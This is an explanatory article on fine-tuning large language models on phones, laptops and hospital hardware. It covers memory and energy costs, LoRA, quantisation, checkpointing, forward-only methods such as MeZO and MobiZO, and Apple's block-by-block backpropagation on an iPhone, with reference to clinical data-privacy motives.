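# On-device fine-tuning of large language models under memory and energy limits, and its risks for clinical use

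## What a training step needs, and why clinics want it done locally

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the program on very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specific set of data, such as one hospital's discharge letters or one person's messages. Developers usually do this on servers in a data centre. On-device fine-tuning runs on the phone, laptop or local workstation that holds the data, so the data doesn't have to leave that device.

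Hospitals have an interest in training models on their own devices because law and policy often keep them from sending patient records to an outside company. Hardware makes this difficult, since training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, and hours of continuous work rather than the seconds needed for a single answer. How much training a phone or an old hospital computer can do depends on what each training step involves.

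### One training step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block multiplies its input by several large matrices of weights. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before it enters the model.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the computer runs a training text through the blocks from first to last. At every position, the final layer produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The intermediate values that the blocks produce, called activations, stay in memory.

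The training step then computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the predictions fit the actual text. The loss is usually the average of −log *p* over all positions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token predicted with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one predicted with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6.

The backward pass then computes how each weight should change to reduce the loss. It starts at the last block and works towards the first. Take one weight matrix *W* that turned an input *x* into an output *y* = *Wx*. The backward pass arrives at this matrix with ȳ, the gradient of the loss with respect to *y* (how much the loss would change for a small change in each element of *y*). From ȳ it computes two things. One is *W*ᵀȳ, the gradient for the input, which the previous block needs in order to continue. The other is ȳ*x*ᵀ,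 the gradient for the weights in *W*. This second product uses *x*, an activation from the forward pass, and that is why the activations have to stay in memory. (Zeroth-order methods escape the requirement by estimating gradients from forward passes alone.)

Last, the optimiser updates the weights. The most common optimiser, Adam, stores two running averages for every trained weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by a small amount proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. The program then discards the gradients and takes the next text. Adapting a model to one person this way takes a few thousand steps over a few hundred records, according to *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026). Running that many steps takes a long time on a phone, though not on a server.

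### The memory sum

Four kinds of values therefore compete for memory: weights, gradients, optimiser values and activations. The standard accounting for the first three comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on training very large models. It assumes mixed precision, in which the multiplications use 16-bit numbers while the optimiser works on a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights. For a model with 3 billion weights, all of them trained, the sum is:

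- 16-bit weights, 2 bytes each: 6 GB
- 16-bit gradients, 2 bytes each: 6 GB
- 32-bit copy of the weights, 4 bytes each: 12 GB
- Adam's first value, 4 bytes each: 12 GB
- Adam's second value, 4 bytes each: 12 GB

That makes 16 bytes per weight and 48 GB in total, before any activations. Running the same model needs only the first 6 GB. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, also use 16 bytes per weight and calculate that a model with 8 billion weights needs over 128 GB. Storing every value in 16 bits and keeping no second copy of the weights reduces the requirement to 8 bytes per weight, or 24 GB for the 3-billion model. *LLMQ* (2025) describes training software for consumer graphics cards that reduces memory use further, but training a 7-billion model in full on a gaming PC still takes about 54 GB, of which 42 GB is optimiser state.

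Memory for activations grows with the number of blocks, the width of each block, the length of the text and the number of texts per step (the batch size). In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model of 1.5 billion weights training on 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens needs about 60 GB for activations, or nearly 2 GB per text. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) lists optimiser values among the main uses of memory at small batch sizes, while activations can take up almost all of it at large ones. On a phone, the batch is usually a single text. This does little harm, because a program can add up the gradients of several texts before it updates the weights. *MobileFineTuner* (2025), a framework for training on phones, found that doing so left the final loss nearly unchanged.

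The final layer's activations are scores for every token in the vocabulary at every position of the text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a text of 1,024 tokens, these scores take about half a gigabyte in 32-bit numbers, and their gradients take the same amount again. Yang and Wen note that in recent models the scores can take more memory than all the preceding activations combined. In *MobileFineTuner*'s tests, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights needed more memory-saving measures than models with more weights because its vocabulary is larger.

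Whether a training run fits on a phone depends on its peak memory, the most it occupies at any moment. A low average does not help if the system terminates the program the first time it exceeds its memory limit.

### LoRA: training a small addition

Most of the 48 GB exists because every weight is being trained. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave the weights of the base model frozen and train a small addition instead. Such an addition is an adapter, and LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the commonest kind. A frozen matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns becomes

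*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, the rank, is small. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but it can only express changes that combine *r* patterns. Hu and colleagues conjectured that fine-tuning rarely needs more than that. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model.

A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix *W* holds 4,194,304 weights. At rank 8, *B* and *A* hold 2,048 × 8 weights each, or 32,768 together, which is less than 1% of the original. If a 3-billion-parameter model has 36 blocks and two such matrices in each block receive an adapter, training updates about 2.4 million weights. At 16 bytes each, the adapter with its gradients and optimiser values takes 38 MB. Frozen weights need no gradients of their own and no optimiser values, so the total drops from 48 GB to little more than the 6 GB of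 the base model.

Hu and colleagues reported the same effect at a much larger scale. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

Researchers disagree about whether adapters this small can learn as much as full fine-tuning. Yang and Wen, who built a system for training all weights, argue that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning on tasks that depend on specialised knowledge. The most systematic test is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), in which the AI company Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the adapters were applied to all the weight matrices and the data contained no more information than the adapters could store.

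The second condition is easy to meet on a personal device. Thinking Machines cites a storage capacity of about 2 bits per weight, measured on artificial data after very long training, and estimates that ordinary text contains about 1 bit of information per token. By these rough figures, the 2.4 million weights above could hold the information in about 4.7 million tokens, while four hundred records of 500 tokens each contain only 200,000. The first condition is harder to meet, because adapters on every matrix slow each step, and many recipes for small devices put them on only two matrices per block.

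### Why the arithmetic falls by only a third

An adapter with under 1% of the weights might suggest a training step with under 1% of the work. It does not come close. Thinking Machines derives the figure from the three products in the training step above. For a square matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns, each of them takes *N*² multiplications per token:

1. *Wx*, in the forward pass
2. *W*ᵀȳ, which carries the gradient back to the previous block
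3. ȳ*x*ᵀ, the gradient for *W* itself

Freezing *W* removes only the third multiplication, which computes the gradient for *W* itself. The forward pass still uses *W*, and so does the backward pass, because the gradient must pass through *W* to reach adapters in earlier blocks. An adapter of rank *R* adds 6*NR* multiplications. For *N* = 2,048 and *R* = 8, full fine-tuning takes 12.6 million multiplications per token in this matrix, and LoRA takes 8.5 million, or 67% as many.

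The measured gain on GPT-3 was somewhat smaller. Hu and colleagues recorded 43.1 tokens per second per graphics card with LoRA and 32.5 without it, which is about a quarter less time per token. LoRA therefore mainly saves memory, and only secondarily time or energy.

### Quantisation and QLoRA

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up the most memory. Quantisation shrinks them by storing each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program stores small integers and a scale factor that converts them back to approximate weights. The simplest method sets the scale so that the weight with the largest absolute value maps to the largest integer, then divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer. If the largest weight is 0.7 and the integers run from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 is stored as 2 and converts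 back to 0.2.

One unusually large weight would make the rounding too coarse for the others. If the same set contained a weight of 7.0, each step would stand for 1.0 and the weight of 0.23 would become zero. Programs therefore divide the matrix into groups, commonly of 64 weights, and give each group its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its group. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. At 4.5 bits each, 3 billion weights take about 1.7 GB.

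Rounding weights to 4 bits works if they stay fixed, but training needs to change them by amounts far smaller than the gap between adjacent 4-bit values. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) therefore freezes the base model in 4 bits and trains a LoRA adapter in 16 bits. Whenever the computation needs a base matrix, the program converts it to 16 bits before multiplying. QLoRA also spaces the 16 possible 4-bit values unevenly to fit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights, and it quantises the scale factors, which reduces their storage from 0.5 to about 0.13 bits per weight.

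These measures cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss in performance compared with 16-bit fine-tuning in their tests, as long as every linear layer had an adapter.

| 3-billion-weight model | Base weights | Adapter, gradients and optimiser values | Total before activations |
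|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 6 GB | 42 GB | 48 GB |
| LoRA on a 16-bit base | 6 GB | 0.04 GB | about 6 GB |
| LoRA on a 4-bit base (QLoRA) | 1.7 GB | 0.04 GB | about 1.7 GB |

### Gradient checkpointing

Neither technique does much to reduce activation memory, which is easy to miss because papers tend to emphasize how few weights a method trains. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tenison, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of adapter on a 1-billion-weight Llama model. IA3, which trains 0.01% of the weights, used 19.8 GB on reasoning tasks. LoRA trained 0.45%, forty-five times as many, yet used slightly less memory, at 19.1 GB. The paper's own method compresses the whole text into one summary before it reaches the adapter. This reduced memory use by 23% at 1,024 tokens but somewhat lowered scores on conversation summarization.

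The older, general remedy is gradient checkpointing, which *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) brought into deep learning. The program divides the network into segments. During the forward pass, it stores only the input to each segment and discards the activations computed inside. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the program runs that segment forward again from the stored input to recover the missing activations, then discards them after use. With 36 equal layers in six segments, memory holds at most six stored inputs and the activations of six layers, instead of the activations of all 36. In general, the memory required grows with the square root of the number of layers. The gradients are unchanged, so the method does not reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues used it to cut memory on a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB.

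Checkpointing adds one forward pass per step. In full fine-tuning, this increases the arithmetic by a third, since the forward pass is one of three equal products. LoRA leaves only two of these products, so the extra pass increases the arithmetic by half. LoRA with checkpointing therefore needs about as many multiplications as full fine-tuning without it. A phone has little choice but to use checkpointing. Even with all three techniques combined, Geyko and colleagues measured peak memory use of 4.1 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens.

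### Energy, machines and places

A device with enough memory for training may still lack the energy. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. The iPhone 17 Pro's battery is rated at 55.6 kilojoules, so a training run that draws a steady 4 watts, about what Geyko and colleagues measured, would empty it in less than four hours. A phone also has to get rid of the heat, and when it can't, its system slows the processor down, which is called throttling. On an AMD server processor, Tenison and colleagues found that LoRA drew an average of 164 watts and used roughly 5,400 joules for one training step, about a tenth of the energy in that phone battery.

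Phones differ widely in memory. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB, of which iOS lets a single application use about 6 GB. Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, give 1 to 4 GB as typical for smartphones. That range is out of date for expensive phones, but a patient's cheap phone may not hold even the quantised base model.

Laptops have more memory and better cooling than phones, and they can run on mains power. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B* page lists speeds of about 22 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro and 93 on a Mac for running a version of this small open model made for phones and computers. Training is slower on both devices.

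Desktop computers and workstations add a separate graphics card with its own fast memory, 24 GB on a good consumer card in 2020 and 32 GB by 2025. Main memory has grown faster, to as much as 256 GB. Yang and Wen's software keeps the optimiser values in main memory and passes the model through the card one layer at a time. On a PC with 256 GB of main memory, it trains all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter model, so a well-equipped workstation can fine-tune without LoRA if necessary.

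Hospital hardware is often less powerful. For *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) used three 24 GB graphics cards at Lausanne University Hospital. The cards were too old for the 16-bit format that many models use, so the software had to convert the weights to 32 bits. At that size, a model with 24 billion weights takes 96 GB, which exceeds the cards' combined 72 GB, so part of it had to sit in slower main memory. The team did no fine-tuning, reasoning that most health institutions lack the computing power for it.

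For patient data, the place of training matters as much as the size of the machine, and there are three possibilities:

- **On the device.** The phone, laptop or workstation that holds the records also trains the model, and the records stay where they are.
- **On the hospital's own server.** Records travel from the wards to a central machine, but remain under the hospital's control.
- **Elsewhere.** A company or university trains the model on other data, and the local device only runs it.

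Published work often calls all three "local", though a model that only runs on a phone has not been trained on that user's data. The arrangements can also be combined. In Geyko and colleagues' set-up, a server first trains a task adapter on records from many people, and the phone then trains a second adapter on one person's history. Results from training in one place do not automatically apply to another. Most experiments with training on phones use everyday material such as product reviews, while most clinical results come from servers and workstations.

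### What clinics hope to gain

The first motive is confidentiality. Leading commercial models process text on the provider's computers. Xu and colleagues list data protection law (the GDPR in the European Union, HIPAA in the United States), ethical commitments and the institution's own policies as obstacles to a hospital sending text to a provider. The second motive is connectivity. Maliakkal and colleagues point to systems that have to work offline, and a rural clinic or a nurse on home visits may have no reliable network.

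Both are good reasons to run a model locally, but a hospital can do that without training one there. It can download a trained model, disconnect the machine and keep every record inside. Local training is necessary only when the model has to learn from records that are not allowed to leave the hospital.

The case for fine-tuning a model on the hospital's own letters rests on their language and style. Developers trained many medical models on published research articles and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Clinical notes, by contrast, contain abbreviations, fragments and habits peculiar to one department. In Lausanne they are also in French, and there is little research on how models handle clinical text in languages other than English. Fine-tuning addresses these differences directly, but a less demanding alternative is to place a few similar past letters in the model's input each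 time and leave its weights unchanged.

Hospitals also want control over the model's life cycle, as Xu and colleagues put it. The provider of an online service can replace its model at any time, and a clinic that tested the old version knows little about the new one. Weights on the hospital's own disk change only when the hospital changes them. LoRA also helps, because the adapter is a small separate file that staff can remove to restore the original base model. But each round of fine-tuning produces a new, untested version, and if training runs on every doctor's laptop, the hospital will soon have a different model on each one.

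## Training with forward passes only: MeZO, PocketLLM and MobiZO

LoRA, quantisation and gradient checkpointing reduce the memory a training step needs, but all three keep the backward pass. Zeroth-order optimisation avoids it by shifting the weights slightly at random, measuring how the loss changes, and computing an update from that change. Running a model takes only forward passes, so a device that can run a model has nearly everything it needs to train one this way.

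### Two losses and one random direction

Call the trained weights θ. They can be all the weights of the model or only those of an adapter. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction *z*, which holds one random number for each trained weight.
2. Add ε*z* to the weights, where ε is a small number such as 0.001, and measure the loss on a few texts.
3. Move the weights to the opposite side, θ − ε*z*, and measure the loss on the same texts.
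4. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2ε, which gives the slope of the loss along *z*.
5. Multiply *z* by this slope to get the gradient estimate, and move the original weights a small distance against it.

As a formula, the estimate is

*ĝ* = [*L*(θ + ε*z*) − *L*(θ − ε*z*)] / 2ε × *z*.

For example, a model might have two weights, *a* and *b*, and the loss 2*a*² + *b*². If both weights start at 1, the loss is 3 and the exact gradient is (4, 2). If the random direction is (1, −0.5) and ε is 0.1, the loss is 3.3225 at (1.1, 0.95) and 2.7225 at (0.9, 1.05). The slope along that direction is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the gradient estimate is 3 × (1, −0.5) = (3, −1.5).

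With a learning rate of 0.1 (the fraction of the gradient that the program subtracts), the weights become 0.7 and 1.15, and the loss falls to about 2.30. The exact gradient would have given 0.6 and 0.8, with a loss of 1.36. The estimate moved *b* in the wrong direction, but the improvement from *a* was larger. The average estimate over many random directions comes very close to the exact gradient because such errors cancel.

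### MeZO's random seed

The two-point estimate dates from the early 1990s. For a language model, *z* is as large as the set of weights it shifts, so training every weight and storing *z* takes twice the memory of running the model.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, which avoids this extra memory use. A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed, so MeZO stores only the seed and regenerates *z* from it four times per step: to shift the weights one way, shift them the other way, restore them and update them. It makes all four changes in place, so it never creates a second copy of the model.

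On one 80 GB graphics card, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while full fine-tuning with Adam could handle at most 2.7 billion. For a model with 13 billion weights, Adam used twelve times as much memory as MeZO. These comparisons somewhat overstate MeZO's advantage because the Adam runs did not use gradient checkpointing, which reduces memory use.

The seed also makes the fine-tuning updates small to store. A run of 20,000 steps can be stored as one starting seed and 20,000 slopes, which take up less than 0.1 MB even for a 66-billion-parameter model. Anyone with the base model can replay the updates from that file without the training data.

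### Noise, and why training works anyway

Each step measures the slope in one direction out of as many as there are trained weights. With *d* weights, a random direction barely lines up with the true gradient: the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√*d*. Most of the update is therefore noise. Malladi and colleagues calculate that the squared length of the estimate is on average

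(*d* + *n* − 1) / *n*

times that of the exact gradient, where *n* is the number of random directions per step. (This holds for directions of length √*d*.) With one direction the factor is simply *d*. For an adapter with 2.4 million weights, it is 2.4 million. More directions reduce the noise, but each costs two more forward passes.

In the worst case, the learning rate has to shrink by the same factor to keep the noise from raising the loss. Training then takes *d* times as many steps, so a 1,000-step job would need 2.4 billion steps.

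Malladi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is far from this worst case. Random changes to the weights do harm only in directions where the loss curves sharply. The harm therefore depends on the effective rank *r*, the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. If ten directions have a curvature of 1 and all the others have none, *r* is 10, whether the model has a thousand weights or a billion. Assuming a low effective rank, they prove that the slowdown grows with *r*/*n* instead of *d*.

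The assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Measuring the effective rank of a large model takes too much computation, so the paper relies on earlier findings that fine-tuning can succeed within fewer than 200 dimensions. Its own experiments are also consistent with the assumption, since training fewer weights through LoRA hardly sped MeZO up. The method also depended on phrasing each task as text to continue, for instance by adding "It was" to a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". This keeps fine-tuning close to what the model learned in its original training.

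On a 13-billion-parameter OPT model (an older open family from Meta) with 1,000 training examples per task, MeZO scored higher than Adam or within 1% of it on seven of eleven general language tests. But on CommitmentBank, a test of what a text implies, the best MeZO version scored 69.6% and Adam scored 83.9%. MeZO also ran for 20,000 steps, while Adam ran for 625. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025), which compared MeZO with exact gradients on an iPhone, states that MeZO usually needs 10 to 100 times as many steps.

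### PocketLLM: ten steps on a phone

A year later, Peng, Fu and Wang (2024) reported the first trial on a phone in *PocketLLM*, running MeZO on an OPPO Reno 6 with 12 GB of memory. They trained RoBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter model that classifies text, on film reviews, and OPT-1.3B on general language tasks.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with MeZO took 4 to 5 GB of memory, and this did not grow with the number of texts per step. Adam needed about 6.6 GB with 8 texts per step and crashed with 64. OPT-1.3B took about 6.5 GB with MeZO. Much of that is probably the weights, which would occupy 5.2 GB in 32-bit numbers.

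Each run lasted only ten steps, enough to show the loss falling slightly but not to produce a useful model. One step of OPT-1.3B took about 1,800 seconds, compared with 2 seconds on a gaming graphics card. At that speed, the 20,000 steps of a typical MeZO run would take about 417 days. The software caused part of the delay. Peng and colleagues used Termux, an app that provides a Linux environment on Android, and left the phone's graphics and AI processors largely idle. They also acknowledged that phone apps often have to stay within about 1 GB of memory.

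### MobiZO: an inference engine that trains

An inference engine is software that runs a trained model efficiently. ExecuTorch, Meta's inference engine for phones, runs a model that a developer has exported on a server as a fixed sequence of operations. Its standard interface has no function for changing weights between runs or for resetting the random seed, so MeZO does not work on ExecuTorch without modification.

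Gao, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2024), in *MobiZO*, avoided the problem by placing the training inside the forward pass. Gao and colleagues published the work at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. Before export, the developer replaces the model's linear layers with modules that contain a LoRA adapter. The matrix *A* stays frozen, and only *B* is trainable. Each module holds two copies of *B*, one shifted by +ε*z* and the other by −ε*z*. Whenever the phone runs the model, the module does three things:

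1. It takes half the difference between the copies, which recovers the previous ε*z*.
2. It removes that shift and updates *B*, using the slope from the previous run, which it receives as an input.
3. It shifts the copies by a new random ε*z* and computes the output of each.

Each run therefore finishes one training step and begins the next. Two copies of *B* take little memory, so the module doesn't need MeZO's seed. ExecuTorch needs no changes except a small random-number operator, which developers can add through its normal extension interface.

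MobiZO also runs its forward passes together. In MeZO, the processor reads all the base weights for each of its two forward passes, and if the weights are stored in 4 bits, it also converts them each time. MobiZO duplicates the input and sends both copies through the model side by side, so it reads and converts each weight only once. It can add several random directions in the same way. It divides the texts among the directions to keep the amount of arithmetic constant, so four directions with four texts each take about as much computation as one direction with sixteen.

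This exchange improved accuracy. On a server, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion model, on six general language tests with 1,000 training examples each. The averages were:

| Method | Steps | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 50.8% |
| MeZO on the same adapter | 20,000 | 70.3% |
| MobiZO with 16 directions | 20,000 | 74.8% |
| Exact gradients on the same adapter | 1,000 | 78.7% |

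MobiZO closes about half the gap between MeZO and exact gradients, but still takes twenty times as many steps as the exact method. Storing the base weights in 4 bits lowered its score by only about half a point.

The speedup is largest for small batches, where reading the weights takes most of the time. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with 8 GB of memory, the time per training step for a 4-bit Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights fell from 3.10 to 1.69 seconds with one 64-token text, but only from 6.46 to 5.38 seconds with eight. On a server GPU, complete runs were up to 1.9 times as fast as MeZO on the same adapter. Memory use rose slightly, from 13.6 to 14.5 GB for the 7-billion-weight model with 16 texts of 256 tokens. A backward pass that stored all its activations took 43.7 GB.

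Gao and colleagues ran TinyLlama on the AI processor of a OnePlus 12 phone. A training step with 16 texts took 2.8 seconds at 64 tokens and 5.76 seconds at 128, so 20,000 steps would take between 16 and 32 hours even without throttling, which they list as a limitation. They checked that the phone produced the same losses as the server but did not report the accuracy of a model trained on the phone.

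Peak memory on the phone reached 4.5 GB, partly because ExecuTorch did not yet support 4-bit weights on that processor. Geyko and colleagues needed less memory to compute exact gradients for a 3-billion-parameter model, so removing the backward pass does not guarantee lower total memory use if the base weights stay in 16 bits.

### Faster variants and their price

Most later variants try to get a better estimate from each step. *FZOO* (2025) compares several shifted versions of the model with one measurement of the unshifted model, so it needs *N* + 1 forward passes for *N* directions instead of 2*N*. That is still more per step than MeZO's two. *HiZOO* (2025) estimates how sharply the loss curves for each weight and adjusts the updates accordingly. This takes one extra forward pass per step.

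Other methods make better use of the measured slopes. *Robust and Efficient Zeroth-Order LLM Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Bayesian Subspace Optimizer* (2026) combines slopes from several directions statistically, accounting for their noise, whereas earlier methods averaged them. *StructZO* (2026) uses many passes per step on a small set of directions that it chooses from the model's activations. It came close to Adam on OPT and Llama 3.1 models without storing activations for a backward pass, but each added direction increases computing time.

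*GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses more directions without more passes. MeZO applies the same random shift to every text in a batch, whereas GRZO gives each text its own shift, generated efficiently by flipping signs in the rows and columns of one shared random matrix. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, this raised the average score over nine tests from 75.6 to 78.6, compared with 80.6 for LoRA with exact gradients. Memory use stayed within 0.5% of that needed to run the model, and each step took 23% longer than with MeZO. The batch size is a drawback for phones, because training diverged with 4 texts per step and was unstable with 8. Tan and colleagues recommend at least 16.

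Two papers from May 2026 cut overhead instead. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports that Adam's separate step sizes for each weight bring little benefit here, and replaces them with a single running number that takes practically no memory. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, rebuilt the training step around a server's inference engine. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a complete step took only 1.16% longer than the forward passes alone, so the main remaining overhead is the number of steps.

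### The case for doing without a backward pass

One argument for MeZO is that it saves enough memory to train a larger, better model. In *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) used MeZO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 12.5 GB of memory, and it reached 82.0% accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter version with backpropagation took 24 GB and reached 78.2%. Both runs used a data-centre GPU, despite the paper's title. Activations account for most of the 24 GB, and backpropagation would need less memory with checkpointing, which avoids storing many of them.

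Checkpointing largely removes the memory advantage of forward-only training. *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen training methods on server GPUs, mostly with LoRA on 4-bit models. Training with exact gradients and checkpointing used about as much memory as the forward-only methods, including the noise-reducing ones, but gave 4.5% to 31.1% higher accuracy and converged 21% to 35% faster.

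The stronger argument for training with forward passes only is that most phone runtimes lack a backward pass. An exact backward pass needs software that can derive the gradient of every operation in the model and run it on the phone's processor, but ExecuTorch and TensorFlow Lite, Google's counterpart, mainly support inference. Geyko and colleagues examined this gap in an audit. Panchal and colleagues regard it as an engineering problem that better frameworks are already solving. Until those frameworks reach ordinary phones, a developer who wants exact gradients has to build much of the training software, whereas MobiZO trains a model on an existing engine that can use the phone's AI processor.

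## Exact gradients in about a gigabyte: Apple's method on an iPhone

In October 2025, Song and Tang of Apple published memory-efficient backpropagation (MeBP), a method that computes exact gradients on an iPhone in only slightly more memory than MeZO needs. This weakens one argument for forward-only training, that a backward pass takes too much memory for a phone. MeBP trains a LoRA adapter on a 4-bit base model with gradient checkpointing, as a server might, but it leaves most of the model in the phone's storage and loads one block at a time.

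### One block at a time

Before training, a developer compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, splits the model into blocks and exports two small programs for each block. The forward program computes the block's output from its input. The backward program takes the same input and the gradient for that output, and returns gradients for the input and the block's adapter.

Software for automatic differentiation normally starts from a single number, the loss, but a block in the middle of the model outputs thousands of numbers. Song and Tang solve this by multiplying each element of the output *y* by its gradient ȳ, which comes from the following block, and adding up the products:

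*s* = Σ ȳᵢ*y*ᵢ.

If ȳ is treated as a constant, *s* has the same gradients as the loss. Suppose a block computes *y* = *wx*, with *w* = 2 and *x* = 3, and the incoming gradient is 0.5. Then *s* = 0.5*wx*, and its gradient is 1 with respect to *x* and 1.5 with respect to *w*. The chain rule gives the same two values for the loss, so the developer can derive each backward program without the rest of the model.

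On the phone, the compressed weights stay in a file that the program maps into memory. Mapping gives the program addresses for the whole file, but the system reads a part from storage only when the program uses it. A training step then runs as follows:

1. The phone loads and decompresses the weights of the first block, runs the block forward and writes its output (the checkpoint) to a mapped file.
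2. It releases those weights and repeats the process for each later block, up to the loss.
3. Going backwards from the last block, it loads and decompresses each block's weights again, reads the checkpoint that holds the block's input, recomputes the activations and derives the gradients.
4. It keeps the adapter's gradients, hands the input's gradient to the preceding block and deletes the checkpoint.
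5. After the first block, the optimiser updates the adapter.

At any moment, memory holds the decompressed weights and activations of one block, plus the whole adapter and its gradients. The adapter takes a few dozen megabytes for models of up to 4 billion weights. Adam's running averages can also stay in a mapped file.

Decompressing the weights accounted for 32% to 43% of the forward pass's running time and 13% to 24% of the backward pass's, although software that multiplies 4-bit weights directly could avoid this. Each training step also goes through the weights twice, so 1,000 steps with a 3-billion-weight model could mean reading about 3 TB from storage, less whatever is still in memory from the previous pass.

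### The last layer

The final layer and the loss calculation determine peak memory, not the transformer blocks. When Song and Tang measured each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, these two steps used the most memory, and the final layer also took the most time. The cause is again the vocabulary, which has about 152,000 entries in this model. For a text of 256 tokens, a block's output takes 0.8 MB in 16-bit numbers, whereas the vocabulary scores take 78 MB. Splitting the model more finely would not lower the peak, because the final layer is already a block of its own.

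Dbouk, Reisser and colleagues (2026) later targeted this layer in *Techniques for Peak Memory Reduction for LoRA Fine-tuning of LLMs*, calculating the loss over a subset of relevant tokens instead of the full vocabulary. Combined with quantisation, checkpoints on disk and masking of the scores, this reduced peak memory by up to 26 times for a 3-billion-weight Llama model and 28 times for a Qwen model of the same size, but the gradients were no longer exact.

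*First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation by computing scores only at the positions of the answer the model has to learn. When the training text is a 500-token product review followed by a one-digit rating, this makes nearly all the scores unnecessary. It does not help when the model has to learn the whole text, for example to pick up a doctor's style of writing letters.

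### Measurements on an iPhone 15 Pro Max

Song and Tang ran MeBP on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with 8 GB of memory, using one text of 256 tokens per step and averaging over ten runs. They compared it with MeZO, using the same block-by-block loading for both.

| Model | MeZO, time per step | MeBP, time per step | MeZO, peak memory | MeBP, peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.68 s | 3.85 s | 319 MB | 320 MB |
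| Gemma 3 1B | 4.88 s | 9.48 s | 564 MB | 569 MB |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.47 s | 9.09 s | 452 MB | 460 MB |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.28 s | 17.96 s | 554 MB | 662 MB |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.86 s | 28.58 s | 962 MB | 1,029 MB |

A step with exact gradients took 43% to 94% longer than a MeZO step and used at most 20% more memory. Gemma 3 1B used more memory than the larger Qwen2.5 1.5B, probably because its vocabulary has about 262,000 entries.

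The paper's abstract and Song and Tang's page on Apple's research site both give "less than 1GB" of memory for models of up to 4 billion weights. The largest model needs more than that, whether a gigabyte is 1,000 or 1,024 MB. This probably would not stop a run, since 1 GB is a rule of thumb from *PocketLLM*, not an iOS limit.

Much of the memory saving comes from leaving the weights in storage. Geyko and colleagues also used 4-bit weights and checkpointed every block, but kept the whole model in memory. Their 3-billion-weight model needed about 2.5 GB at 256 tokens, nearly four times as much as Qwen2.5 3B with MeBP.

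Longer texts quickly take up the memory that the method saves. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, memory use rose from 405 MB at 128 tokens to 994 MB at 1,024, and the time per step rose from 6.9 to 34.4 seconds. Song and Tang therefore recommend the method for messages, short emails and instructions. A hospital discharge letter can easily exceed 1,024 tokens, the longest text they tried.

### Five hours or twelve days

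Whether the slower step is worth it depends on how many steps each method needs. To test this, Song and Tang trained the same Qwen and Gemma models on a server, with a LoRA adapter on every linear layer. They used 2,048 Wikipedia passages and ran 1,000 steps with exact gradients and 100,000 with MeZO. With exact gradients, the models' predictions improved substantially within the first 100 steps. MeZO had made little progress after 1,000 steps, and after 100,000 each model still had higher loss and lower accuracy than the same model trained with exact gradients. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, three improved zeroth-order methods, including *FZOO* and *HiZOO*, learned faster than MeZO but also ended up worse than exact gradients.

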